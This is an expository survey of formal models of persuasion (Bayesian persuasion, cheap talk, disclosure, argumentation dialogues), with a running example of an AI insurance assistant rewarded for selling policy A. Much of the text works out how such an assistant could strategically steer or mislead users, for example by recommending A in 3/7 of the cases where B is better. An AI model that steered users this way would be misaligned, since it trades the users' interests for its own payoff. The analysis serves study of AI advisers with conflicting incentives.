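# Formal models of discussion and persuasion between an agent with fixed preferences and a user

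## The parts of a model of persuasion

Formal models of persuasion describe mathematically a conversation that comes before a choice. One party, the persuader, speaks to influence the choice, and the other, the decider, listens and then chooses. Economists use such models to study advertising, lobbying, litigation and financial disclosure. Argumentation theorists, who study how reasons support and defeat one another, have developed versions for dialogue between software agents, and political theorists have done the same for public deliberation. AI researchers now draw on this work too, since a person who consults an AI system before a decision is in much the same position as a judge listening to a prosecutor. Depending on the field, the persuader is also called the sender, speaker or proponent, and the decider is called the receiver, listener or persuadee.

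Many of these models assume that talk cannot change the preferences of at least one of the two parties. Talk is also the only means of influence. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, define a persuasive communication as a message from someone with at least a potential interest in changing another's behaviour, and they exclude payments and coercion. Steering means moving the decider's choice toward what the persuader prefers. Manipulation is steering by illegitimate means, though writers disagree about which means are illegitimate.

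### A running example

A user must choose between two insurance policies, A and B. The probability that A suits the user better is 0.3; otherwise B does. The user gets 1 for picking the better policy and 0 for picking the other. An AI assistant advises the user and gets 1 whenever the user picks A, even if B is better. The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor who always wants a conviction faces a judge who wants to convict only the guilty.

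Without advice, the user picks B, which is the right choice seven times in ten, and the assistant gets nothing. In the three cases out of ten where A is better, both gain if the user picks A. In the other seven, the assistant still wants the user to pick A, but the user is better off with B. The user cannot tell which kind of case this is.

Turning a story like this into a formal model requires specifying eight things. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) specifies all eight for a user who consults several AI models at once. In one of its examples, a doctor asks medical language models about treatments, and each model is biased toward a particular company's drugs.

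| Part | Running example | Collina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A or B | A set of actions open to the user |
| States of the world | A is better, or B is better | A set of states that no party observes directly |
| Utilities | User: 1 for the better policy, else 0. Assistant: 1 for A, else 0 | For each party, a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of action and state |
| Who knows what | Both know the figure 0.3; the assistant has, or can get, further evidence | The user has some observations, the AI models have others, and all parties know how likely each combination is |
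| Messages | A report about policy A | Anything in a given set of messages |
| Order and number of rounds | One message from the assistant | A set number of rounds; in each, the user writes to every model and every model replies |
| How the decider forms beliefs | Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule, applied to the whole transcript |
| How the conversation ends | The user chooses after the message | The rounds run out, and the user takes the action that looks best |

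The row on knowledge matters more than its wording suggests. In the running example, information flows one way. In the doctor's case it can flow both ways, because she has examined the patient and the language models have not, so a single message may not be enough.

Argumentation theorists divide a model of persuasion into different parts. Prakken's general framework for dialogue systems includes a goal, participants with roles, a language for the topic, a language for the moves made about it, a protocol that fixes which moves are allowed at each point, and rules for the effects of utterances and for the outcome. The protocol covers what the table lists separately as messages, rounds and ending. The framework does not include utilities, although some systems add them.

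### Utility, belief and choice

A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one party. An outcome consists of the option chosen and the state of the world. If the user chooses policy A, for example, the outcome is worth 1 to the user when A is the better policy and 0 when B is. Since the user does not know the state, they must compare the policies by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Before any advice, policy A has an expected utility of 0.3 and policy B has one of 0.7.

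The probabilities that the decider holds before a message are the prior, and those held afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. Suppose that the assistant runs a check on policy A and reports the result truthfully. If A is the better policy it passes the check with probability 0.8; if B is the better one, A still passes with probability 0.2. The assistant reports a pass. Out of 100 choices like this one, A is better in 30, and passes in 24 of them. B is better in the other 70, and A passes in 14 of those. That makes 38 passes, of which 24 are cases where A really is better:

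posterior = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The posterior probability of a state is its prior probability times the probability of the message in that state, divided by the total probability of the message. Policy A now has an expected utility of 0.63 against 0.37 for B, so the user switches to A. If A had failed the check, the posterior would have been 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, and the user would have stayed with B.

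The user's choice changes when the posterior crosses one half. At exactly one half the two policies are equally good, so the model needs a rule for breaking ties. Kamenica and Gentzkow have the decider break them in the persuader's favour. Collina and colleagues allow any fixed rule announced in advance.

### Equilibrium and commitment

The calculation above assumed that the user knows the figures 0.8 and 0.2. If the assistant could misreport the check or keep quiet about a failure, the user could learn less from the word "pass", and how much less would depend on what the user expects of the assistant. The best thing for the assistant to say depends in turn on how the user will react. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the assistant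 says in every state, or what the user chooses after every message.

Suppose the assistant recommends A in every state and the user picks B whatever the assistant says. This is an equilibrium if the assistant is free to say anything. The assistant cannot gain by changing its recommendation, because the user ignores it, and the user has no reason to listen, because the recommendation is the same in every state. An equilibrium therefore need not be a good outcome for either player, and a game may have several equilibria.

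Under commitment, the persuader fixes its rule for speaking, and the decider learns that rule, before they start talking. In the courtroom story, the prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result. Collina and colleagues suggest that a company that deploys a language model with fixed weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds) has in effect committed to a rule for every conversation the model will have.

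It is plausible that an assistant's rule for choosing messages is fixed, but less plausible that the user knows the rule. Collina and colleagues grant that the user observes it only indirectly, from which product it is and how it has responded in the past. Someone who has seen a few dozen replies has a rough sense of an assistant's leanings but doesn't know the exact probability of each message in each state. Doubts about commitment also arise outside AI. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) starts from the point that a persuader's power to commit is questionable in many applications.

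Commitment can also be partial. In a laboratory design that Frechette (2017) presented, the persuader chooses a rule for sending messages, which the decider sees. The persuader then learns the colour of a ball and may secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the original rule with a known probability, and otherwise from the revised one. Commitment is full when that probability is 1 and absent when it is 0. If it is 0 and the decider also cannot check the messages, the game is what economists call cheap talk.

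### What fixed preferences rule in and out

A party has fixed preferences if its utility function over outcomes stays the same throughout the conversation. If a user wanted B in the morning and wants A after talking to the assistant, we would ordinarily say that the user's preferences changed, but in the model only a belief changed, since the better policy was always worth 1. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for choices that unfold over several steps. The value of an action depends on both the utility function and what the agent expects to happen next, including what the partner will do, so it can change while the preferences stay the same.

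*Efficiency in Persuasion Dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon) separates each agent's facts, which grow as the agents talk, from its preferences, which never change. In its example, Bert, a stranger in town, is standing outside Burger World with Wilma, a local who would rather send him to the Thai Palace. Bert gives a restaurant 6 points for good quality, 2 for being cheap, 1 for being close and 2 for serving alcohol. Burger World is cheap and close, so it has 3 points. Wilma tells him that the Thai Palace is also cheap, though a walk away, and when he asks about quality, she says that it is good and Burger World is not. The Thai Palace now has 8 points, and Burger World can reach 5 at most, if it serves alcohol. Bert agrees to the Thai Palace without asking about alcohol, because no answer could reverse the order.

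Nothing Wilma said changed Bert's weights of 6, 2, 1 and 2. If she had argued that a good walk before dinner is worth more than Bert thinks, she would have been trying to change those weights, which Atkinson and colleagues call higher-order persuasion and set aside. Talk can, however, introduce a new option. If Wilma had mentioned a third restaurant that Bert had never heard of, his weights and the facts about the restaurant would already have determined how much he would like it.

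Besides changes of taste, the assumption excludes incentives. Kamenica and Gentzkow do not let the persuader make transfers or affect the decider's payoffs in any way, so the persuader cannot offer a discount on policy A or make a threat. The assumption also excludes messages that act directly on what people enjoy or want. DellaVigna and Gentzkow call models with such messages preference-based, as opposed to belief-based. They mention a shampoo whose slogan promised silk in the bottle, although the firm acknowledged that silk did nothing for the shampoo's performance. They add that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice, because imagery with no information in it can still affect what people notice and therefore what they believe.

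Fixed preferences are a simplification when applied to people, and probably a more accurate one for choosing insurance than for choosing shampoo. In software, a designer can try to impose them. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiation, a language model plays the user. Its instructions tell it to judge each final proposal by the utilities supplied, not to invent preferences, and never to turn a soft target into a strict requirement. Without these instructions, a language model would probably sometimes invent preferences or treat soft targets as strict. Writing a utility function into a prompt does not guarantee that the model's choices will follow it.

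### Who persuades whom

In the running insurance example, the assistant persuades and the user decides. The assistant's objective is fixed: it receives a payoff of 1 when the user chooses policy A, whatever the state, and nothing the user reveals about their needs can change that. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game in which the AI system aims to maximise the user's own utility without knowing what it is. In that game, a message about what the user values changes which action the system should take, whereas in the insurance example it would only help the assistant choose what to say.

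The roles can also be reversed. Suppose that an employee wants a company's AI purchasing agent to approve laptop A. The agent gets 1 if it approves the laptop that better fits the company's needs, and the employee gets 1 if it approves A. Formally, this is the running example with the labels swapped, but the conversation tends to differ. The employee makes proposals and supports them with reasons, can suggest a laptop that was on nobody's list, and may have only a vague idea of how the agent scores proposals.

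Researchers have built several versions of this arrangement. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), each decider is a language model with a table of utilities that it does not disclose. It can score a solution proposed to it but cannot revise one, so the other side has to use its feedback to find a good solution. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models a user who asks an AI agent to write an email. Part of the agent's objective is a fixed penalty of 0.2 on humour. The rest comes from what the user declares, and the user decides how strongly to state a wish for jokes. In *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, Black and Atkinson have each agent choose its arguments using a model of what matters to the recipient. Their agents can agree on an action that each finds acceptable while still disagreeing about why it is good.

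Swapping the roles also changes which party is committed to a rule. If fixed weights amount to a fixed rule of conduct, then in the purchasing case the decider follows that rule, and an employee who can restart the conversation can try one set of reasons after another against it.

### Four views of how persuasion works

In some models, such as Kamenica and Gentzkow's, the persuader chooses what information the decider will receive, and the decider updates by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. Argumentation theorists such as Prakken treat persuasion as an exchange of claims, challenges and counterarguments, with rules that determine which moves each party can make and how the outcome is decided. *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (Chung and Duggan, 2020) starts from a set of positions, a set of reasons for preferring one position to another, and a protocol for the order in which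 they come up. A discussion is then a series of proposals, each of which may replace the one before it. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), the persuader offers a way of interpreting the data, and the decider finds it more compelling the better it explains the data.

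## The view that persuasion works through selected information

Economists usually begin with a decider who reasons correctly. In the insurance example, this is a user who knows what the assistant wants and what it can say, and who applies Bayes' rule to every message. Nobody can mislead such a user on average. The check on policy A raised the user's probability that A is better to 0.63 in 38 cases out of 100 and lowered it to 0.10 in the other 62, which averages to the user's starting probability of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct reasoning requires only that the posteriors average to the prior. Any distribution of posteriors that meets this condition can be produced by some way of releasing information.

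A persuader can therefore only select what the decider learns. This can still help the persuader, because the decider's choice changes only when their belief crosses a threshold. If a failed check lowers the user's probability from 0.3 to 0.10, the assistant loses nothing, since the user was going to pick B anyway. If a pass raises it to 0.63, the user switches to the option the assistant prefers.

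How far the assistant can exploit this depends on the protocol. Suppose from now on that it knows which policy is better and sends a single message. Under cheap talk, it can say anything. Under a second protocol, it can withhold information but can't lie, as when every claim must come with a document. Under a third, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayesian persuasion, it commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each state. The outcomes differ a great deal across the three protocols, even though the utilities and the prior are the same.

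### Cheap talk

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when sending a message doesn't itself change anyone's payoff, messages commit nobody to anything, and the decider can't check them. Suppose one of the assistant's messages led the user to choose A more often than another did. The assistant would send that message whichever policy was better, so the user would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium, then, all the messages the assistant uses must lead to A equally often. The user's posterior probability that A is better averages 0.3 across messages, so at least one message leaves it at 0.3 or below, where the user picks B for certain. Every other message the assistant uses must therefore lead to B as well.

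The assistant never persuades the user to choose policy A, and the user is right seven times in ten, the same as without advice. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a game theory course at MIT, gives a persuader who always wants the same one of two actions as a standard case in which talk is useless. Both parties lose, because anything the assistant could say in favor of A when A is better, it would also say when B is better.

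Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied milder conflicts. Suppose the user has settled on a policy and now has to choose an amount of cover, a, between 0 and 1. The ideal amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the assistant knows it. The assistant would like the user to buy a little more than the ideal amount, and the bias b measures how much more:

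user's loss = (a − θ)²

assistant's loss = (a − θ − b)²

In *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, Jiang (2025) interprets the same formulas as describing a manager who enjoys running a big firm and wants shareholders to invest somewhat more than the firm's prospects justify.

Reporting θ exactly is not an equilibrium here. If the user believed every figure, the assistant would report θ + b, and if the user then subtracted b from every report, the assistant would add more. A vaguer report can be an equilibrium, with the assistant saying only which of several intervals contains θ. The user has no reason to favour any point in that interval, so they buy the amount at its midpoint.

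The intervals cannot be just any intervals. Take three neighbouring boundaries r < s < t. When θ is exactly s, the assistant must be indifferent between the two midpoints, (r + s)/2 and (s + t)/2, or it would misreport cases close to the boundary. It is indifferent when its own ideal, s + b, lies halfway between them:

s + b = (r + 2s + t)/4, and therefore t − s = (s − r) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length L, the lengths of N intervals add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L must be positive, so the condition for an equilibrium with N intervals is 2N(N − 1)b < 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) lists the resulting limits on the bias: below 1/4 for two intervals, below 1/12 for three and below 1/24 for four. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the assistant cannot convey any information.

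With a bias of 0.1, two intervals are possible (2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4) and three are not (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2). The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the assistant can tell the user whether the ideal amount is below or above 0.3, and the user buys 0.15 or 0.65 accordingly. When θ is 0.3, the assistant would like the user to buy 0.4, which is equally far from both. When θ is 0.2, it would like the user to buy 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it honestly reports the lower interval. Because the lower interval is shorter, a persuader known to prefer large amounts can be more precise when it recommends a small one.

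Advice reduces the user's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The assistant's average loss is always the user's plus b², so it falls too, from 0.093 to 0.041. If the assistant could bind itself to report θ exactly, the user's loss would be 0 and the assistant's would be 0.01, so before it learns θ, the assistant would prefer to give up the ability to lie.

Some of this depends on θ varying continuously, so that the assistant can exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky works through a case in which the ideal amount can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, honesty fails because the assistant prefers 1/4 when it knows the ideal amount is 0. With a bias of 0.1, it would be honest, because even the smallest lie would lead to an amount further from what it wants than the truth would.

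A given bias usually allows several equilibria. There is always one, called babbling, in which the user ignores every message. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both parties would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if asked before the assistant learns the state. Wolitzky describes later work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that gives another reason to expect this equilibrium. If the user ignored all messages and bought 0.5, an assistant with a bias of 0.1 that knew the right amount was 0 would want to reveal this, because it would like the user to buy 0.1, and 0 is much closer to that than 0.5 is. In the equilibrium with two intervals, it would not want to reveal this, because the user already buys 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is.

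Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof that interval equilibria exist and gave a correct one, so the theorem stands. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) applies the interval model to language models, comparing what they reveal with the most informative equilibrium. The premise is that an adviser who conveys more intervals than that equilibrium contains is more forthcoming than its interests would make it.

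### Persuaders who always want the same thing

In the interval model, the assistant's preferences depend on θ, but in the running example it wants A in every state. Economists call such preferences state-independent and long thought they ruled out cheap talk. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that this is true only when the persuader's information concerns a single dimension.

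A seller has two products, and a buyer will buy at most one. The buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller knows both product values and wants to make a sale, but doesn't care which product the buyer chooses. Without advice, the buyer expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the probability of a sale rises to 2/3, because the better product is worth 2/3 on average. The seller has no reason to lie, since naming the worse product would make a sale just as likely. An insurance assistant that earned the same commission on two policies could likewise tell the user which was better, although it could not credibly say that either was worth having.

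The argument does not need equal commissions. Chakraborty and Harbaugh imagine a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network wants its audience to think both are serious, but it cares four times as much about the first. The possible states form a square, which a line through the center divides in two. The network reports only which side contains the true state, and each report gives the audience a pair of estimates. Rotating the line by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, so the report the network preferred at the start becomes the one it likes less. The estimates change smoothly as the line rotates, so at some angle the network must be indifferent between the two reports.

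If all states are equally likely, that angle can be calculated. One answer leaves the audience with estimates of about 0.56 for the first scandal and 0.26 for the second, and the other leaves it with 0.44 and 0.74. Playing up the scandal that the network cares more about raises the audience's estimate of it only slightly, because the audience allows for the network's motive. The network weights the first scandal four times as heavily as the second, so either answer is worth 2.5 to it, the same as silence, even though the audience learns something.

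Whether the persuader gains from talking depends on its preferences. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that it gains if it always prefers a mixture of high and low estimates to middling ones. The seller has this preference because a sale needs only one good product. A persuader that prefers middling estimates loses from informative talk, even though the talk is an equilibrium. Wolitzky doubts that equilibria in which the persuader loses are reasonable, since a persuader that could stay silent would do so.

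Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that such a persuader can also become credible by making its favourite message less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. The think tank gets 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does.

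Honest advice does not work, because the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time. But suppose it always recommends reform 2 when that is the good one, and also recommends it one time in three when reform 1 is the good one. A recommendation of reform 2 now leaves the lawmaker at exactly 3/4:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 3/4

At that point the lawmaker is indifferent between passing reform 2 and doing nothing, and can do each half the time. Recommending reform 2 then gives the think tank an average payoff of 1, the same as recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to depart from the plan. If it said nothing, it would get 0. In the running example no such plan exists, because the assistant has no second-best sale it could make instead.

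Lipnowski and Ravid also consider a broker who earns a fee on every trade. In the best equilibrium for both sides, the broker tells the investor only whether to hold more or less than a certain amount. That amount does not depend on the fee, so the investor gets the same advice for less money when the fee is lower.

All these equilibria need the persuader to be indifferent between its messages, and economists disagree about how robust that makes them. In the think tank's plan, the frequency of each message depends on which reform is good, although the think tank does not care which one is. Wolitzky points out that any small private preference between the messages could determine which one is sent, leaving the messages uninformative. In *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023), Diehl and Kuzmics report a proof that no informative equilibrium of Chakraborty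 and Harbaugh's kind survives slight uncertainty about the persuader's preferences. They also find that if the uncertainty is instead about whether the persuader cares a little about the state, some equilibria do survive when there are two states, and the best payoff the persuader can robustly obtain is the one that Lipnowski and Ravid calculated. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that talk can stay informative if there is a small chance that the persuader is of a quite different type. For an AI assistant, Diehl and Kuzmics's first result is probably the most worrying, since users rarely know exactly what the company behind an assistant earns on each product.

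### Evidence that the user can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, divides most of the theory of direct communication into cheap-talk models and models in which the persuader can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain persuasion by a seller who can withhold information but cannot lie. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may print any true statement on the label, however vague, or leave it blank. Suppose a label promises at least six apples. The buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. Since buyers always assume the worst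 that the label allows, the seller may as well print the true number.

Economists call this unravelling. The seller with 100 apples has a reason to say so. The seller with 99 is then the best of those still silent and has a reason to speak too, and so on down to the empty box. Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication is costless and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything.

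In the running example, suppose the assistant holds a document that proves which policy is better. When A is better, it shows the document and the user picks A. When B is better, it would rather keep quiet, but the user knows that it has the document and would have shown it if the document favoured A, so the user picks B. The user is always right, and the assistant sells A in 30 cases out of 100, whereas under cheap talk it never sells A. The assistant benefits from being unable to lie, because the user can now believe it when it recommends A.

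Grossman asked whether the law should require sellers to disclose what they know, as well as forbid them to lie. In his model, a disclosure law is unnecessary, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. That conclusion depends on whether the seller's claims can be checked. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but nobody can verify that a product will "make the buyer happy", and a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers is too vague to check. Much of what an assistant says about whether a policy suits a particular person is, like the doctor's claim, hard to check.

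The user must also know that the assistant has the evidence. If some sellers had never counted their apples, a blank label might come from one of them, and the buyer could no longer assume that the box was empty. A seller with few apples could then leave the label blank and be mistaken for one who had not counted.

Unravelling also requires that a sender with better news always gain by disclosing it. This holds in the running example because each extra apple raises the price, but it fails for a choice between two policies. Suppose the prior probability that A is better were 0.6 instead of 0.3. The assistant could then show nothing in either state, and the user, having learned nothing, would pick A and be wrong 40% of the time. When A really was better, the assistant would gain nothing by proving it, because the user would pick A anyway, so the unravelling would never start. Full disclosure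 is also an equilibrium here if the user resolves to pick B whenever no document appears. But the user has to adopt that rule, and the assistant has no reason to encourage it.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The assistant now commits to a signalling scheme before it learns which policy is better. The scheme gives the probability of each message in each state. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader loses nothing by using only recommendations that the decider is willing to follow. So the assistant needs to choose only the probability p of recommending A when A is better and the probability q of recommending A when B is better.

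A recommendation of A leaves the user with a posterior of at least one half, and so willing to follow it, if

0.3p ≥ 0.7q

The assistant sells A with probability 0.3p + 0.7q. Raising p adds sales and allows a higher q, so the best p is 1. The best q is then the highest the user will tolerate, 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. With these values, the assistant sells A with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Out of 100 users, 30 would be better off with A and 70 with B. The assistant recommends A to all of the first group and to 30 of the second, and it recommends B to the other 40. Every user knows that B is better 70% of the time and that the assistant designed the scheme to sell A. Everybody still follows the advice, because the 60 users who hear "A" know that there is an even chance that it is wrong and have nothing better to go on.

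| Protocol | How often the user picks A | How often the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0.7 |
| Verifiable evidence | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian persuasion | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Under both cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, 30 users out of 100 choose the wrong policy. Under cheap talk they miss a better policy A, while under Bayesian persuasion they buy A when B was better. Users do no worse in either case than they would without advice, and this holds generally for a decision-maker who knows the rule behind the messages. With the check described earlier, 80 users out of 100 would have chosen correctly, but only 38 would have bought A, so an assistant that can choose its own test will not choose that one.

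Two features of the assistant's best scheme hold more generally. First, when the user picks B, the option the assistant likes least, the user is certain that B is better. If the assistant ever recommended B when A was better, it could recommend A in those cases instead, and the user would pick A more often. Second, when the user picks A, the user is indifferent between A and B. If the user strictly preferred A after the recommendation, the assistant could recommend A in a few more cases where B was better, and the user would still follow the recommendation.

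### The concave envelope

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method for finding the best scheme is geometric. It uses a graph with the user's probability that A is better on the horizontal axis and the assistant's payoff on the vertical axis. In the running example, the payoff is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upwards. A signalling scheme splits the prior into several posteriors whose average, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the prior. The assistant's expected payoff is the average of the graph's heights at those posteriors, with the same weights. So by splitting the prior between two posteriors, the assistant can reach the height, at the prior, of the straight line that joins their points on the graph.

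The best it can do at every prior is the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. This curve is the concave envelope. Here it rises in a straight line from 0, at a probability of 0, to 1, at a probability of one half, and is flat after that. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6. The straight part runs between posteriors of 0 and 0.5, so those are the beliefs that the best scheme produces, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6:

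0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The scheme follows from Bayes' rule. The user hears "A" with probability 0.6, and B is better in half of those cases, so the probability that the user hears "A" and B is better is 0.3. Since B is better with probability 0.7, the assistant must recommend A in 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, of the cases where B is better.

The assistant cannot improve on silence wherever the envelope touches the graph, which includes every prior from one half upwards, where the user already picks A. If the graph never bends upwards, the assistant does best to reveal nothing, whatever the prior, and if it bends upwards everywhere, the assistant does best to reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that under commitment, closer preferences can bring less communication, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model they bring more.

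Lipnowski and Ravid adapted the method to cheap talk by a persuader with state-independent preferences. Such a persuader must get the same payoff from every message it uses, so it can join two points on the graph only if they are at the same height. Allowing only flat lines gives a lower curve, the quasiconcave envelope. In the think tank example, where the prior is one half, the quasiconcave envelope has a height of 1 and the concave envelope has a height of 5/3. The concave envelope is higher because, with commitment, the think tank could get the lawmaker to pass reform 2 every time it recommended that reform. Commitment is therefore worth 2/3 to the think tank.

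In the running example, flat lines do not help the assistant, because no belief below 0.3 leads the user to pick A. The quasiconcave envelope at 0.3 is therefore 0, and commitment is worth the whole 0.6. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, apart from exceptional cases, a persuader with state-independent preferences benefits from commitment exactly when its best committed scheme involves randomising, as the assistant's does when B is better. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that, for the same kind of persuader, cheap talk is efficient only if it leads to the persuader's favourite action for certain. Otherwise some other arrangement would be better for one party without being worse for the other, as verifiable evidence is in the running example.

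### Whether a deployed assistant can commit

The figure of 0.6 depends on the assistant keeping to its scheme. When B is better, the scheme tells it to recommend B four times in seven, even though it would do better each time by recommending A. If it always recommended A, the recommendation would give the user no information, and sales would fall to zero. Wolitzky calls the commitment assumption "often inappropriate", and that seems to be true of an assistant that talks to each user in private about matters the user cannot check.

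Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where something outside the conversation enforces it. Besides the prosecutor's legal duty to report, they cite medical journals, which will not consider a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A school can fix a coarse grading policy, and a software company can hand out a limited trial version. They also show that the persuader may conceal some results, provided that the decider knows which test it ran and can verify whatever it reports, because a sceptical decider will assume the worst about anything withheld. Where none of this applies, their result still sets an upper limit, since no other form of communication gives the persuader more than commitment does. Whatever the assistant's real situation, it cannot sell A to more than 60% of users who reason correctly and understand the game.

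Collina and colleagues suggest a reply for AI systems, which is that fixed weights are themselves a commitment. This is partly right, because a human salesman can decide halfway through a conversation to shade the truth, whereas a model's tendency to do so was settled before the conversation began. But the user also has to know the rule, and the persuader has to choose it with that in mind.

It matters a good deal whether the user knows the rule. Suppose the user believes that the assistant recommends A in 3/7 of the cases where B is better, but it actually recommends A in all of them. The user follows every recommendation and is right only 30 times in 100, far worse than anything in the table. This can happen even when the model's weights are fixed. Published tests of how often a model recommends each product, and how often its recommendations are right, might help users roughly as trial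 registration helps journals. The tests would have to cover the assistant as deployed, since a company can change the instructions it gives a model without changing the weights.

The result also depends on how the developer arrives at the rule. To reach 60%, the developer would have to stop at recommending A in 3/7 of the cases in which B is better, because users would otherwise stop listening. If the developer instead trains the model to maximise sales to users who still trust it, training rewards recommending A in more and more of those cases, because these users keep buying. The finished model's weights are fixed, but it recommends A in every state, as an assistant without any commitment would. Once users realise this, they will ignore its recommendations.

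Reputation might replace commitment, since an assistant meets many users. Lipnowski and Ravid cite work by Best and Quigley on a long-lived persuader who faces a series of short-lived deciders. Such a persuader can credibly sort the states into groups and report which group the true state is in, but it cannot credibly randomise unless it communicates through a suitable mediator. Randomising is a problem in the insurance example because a wrong recommendation could be one of the 3/7 that the scheme allows or a lie, and later users cannot tell which. With only two states, sorting them means revealing either everything or nothing. A good reputation would then bring the assistant sales of 30%, the same as with verifiable evidence, and the user would always be right.

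## The view that persuasion is an exchange of arguments under rules

Argumentation theorists start from what people do in conversation. A user who hears "take policy A" asks why, gets a reason, and finds fault with it, and the assistant then gives a better reason or backs down. On this view, arguments and counterarguments are what change people's minds, so a model has to represent claims and challenges and let people concede points and take claims back. In the economists' models, by contrast, the wording of a message hardly matters. The user learns from how often the assistant sends each message in each state, so the assistant could replace "A suits you better" with any other signal used in the same way.

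Most of these models determine which conclusions survive the arguments the parties have put forward. They contain no prior or posterior, so they do not estimate how likely it is that policy A is better.

### Types of dialogue

Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* lists six types of dialogue, which the philosopher Douglas Walton classified by their goals. In a persuasion dialogue, the parties try to resolve a difference of opinion. In a negotiation, they try to settle a conflict of interest by making a deal. In information seeking, one party passes knowledge to another. In an inquiry, the parties try to increase what they both know and agree on, and in a deliberation, they try to decide what to do. The sixth type is the quarrel, a verbal substitute for a fight.

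One type of dialogue can turn into another. A user who asks what policy A covers is seeking information, but if the user doubts the answer, the conversation becomes a persuasion dialogue. Walton and his co-author Erik Krabbe thought both parties need to recognise which type they are in. Otherwise, as Atkinson and colleagues explain, misunderstandings arise and fallacies become possible. An assistant that earns money only on policy A creates this risk. It is persuading from its first sentence, while the user may think it is just answering questions.

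The types also differ in whose preferences count. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the group in a deliberation has to agree on which desires to adopt, and nobody's desires take priority. In a persuasion dialogue about a choice, only the decider's preferences matter. Bert therefore has no reason to eat at the Thai Palace just because Wilma likes it, though her taste may explain why she recommends it.

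### Moves, commitments and winning

A persuasion dialogue in Prakken's sense has a topic, such as "policy A is the better choice", which the proponent supports and the opponent doubts. Each party has commitments, which are the statements it has publicly taken responsibility for. These need not match its beliefs. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence in court although he knows he is guilty.

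The table shows the moves in one of Prakken's own systems. Here p stands for any statement and S for a set of reasons.

| Move | Speaker's commitments | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Adds p | Ask why p | Concede p |
| Ask why p | No change | Give reasons S for p | Retract p |
| Give reasons S for p | Adds S and p | Ask why for any reason in S, or give a counterargument that defeats this one | Concede a reason in S, or concede p |
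| Concede p | Adds p | None | None |
| Retract p | Removes p | None | None |

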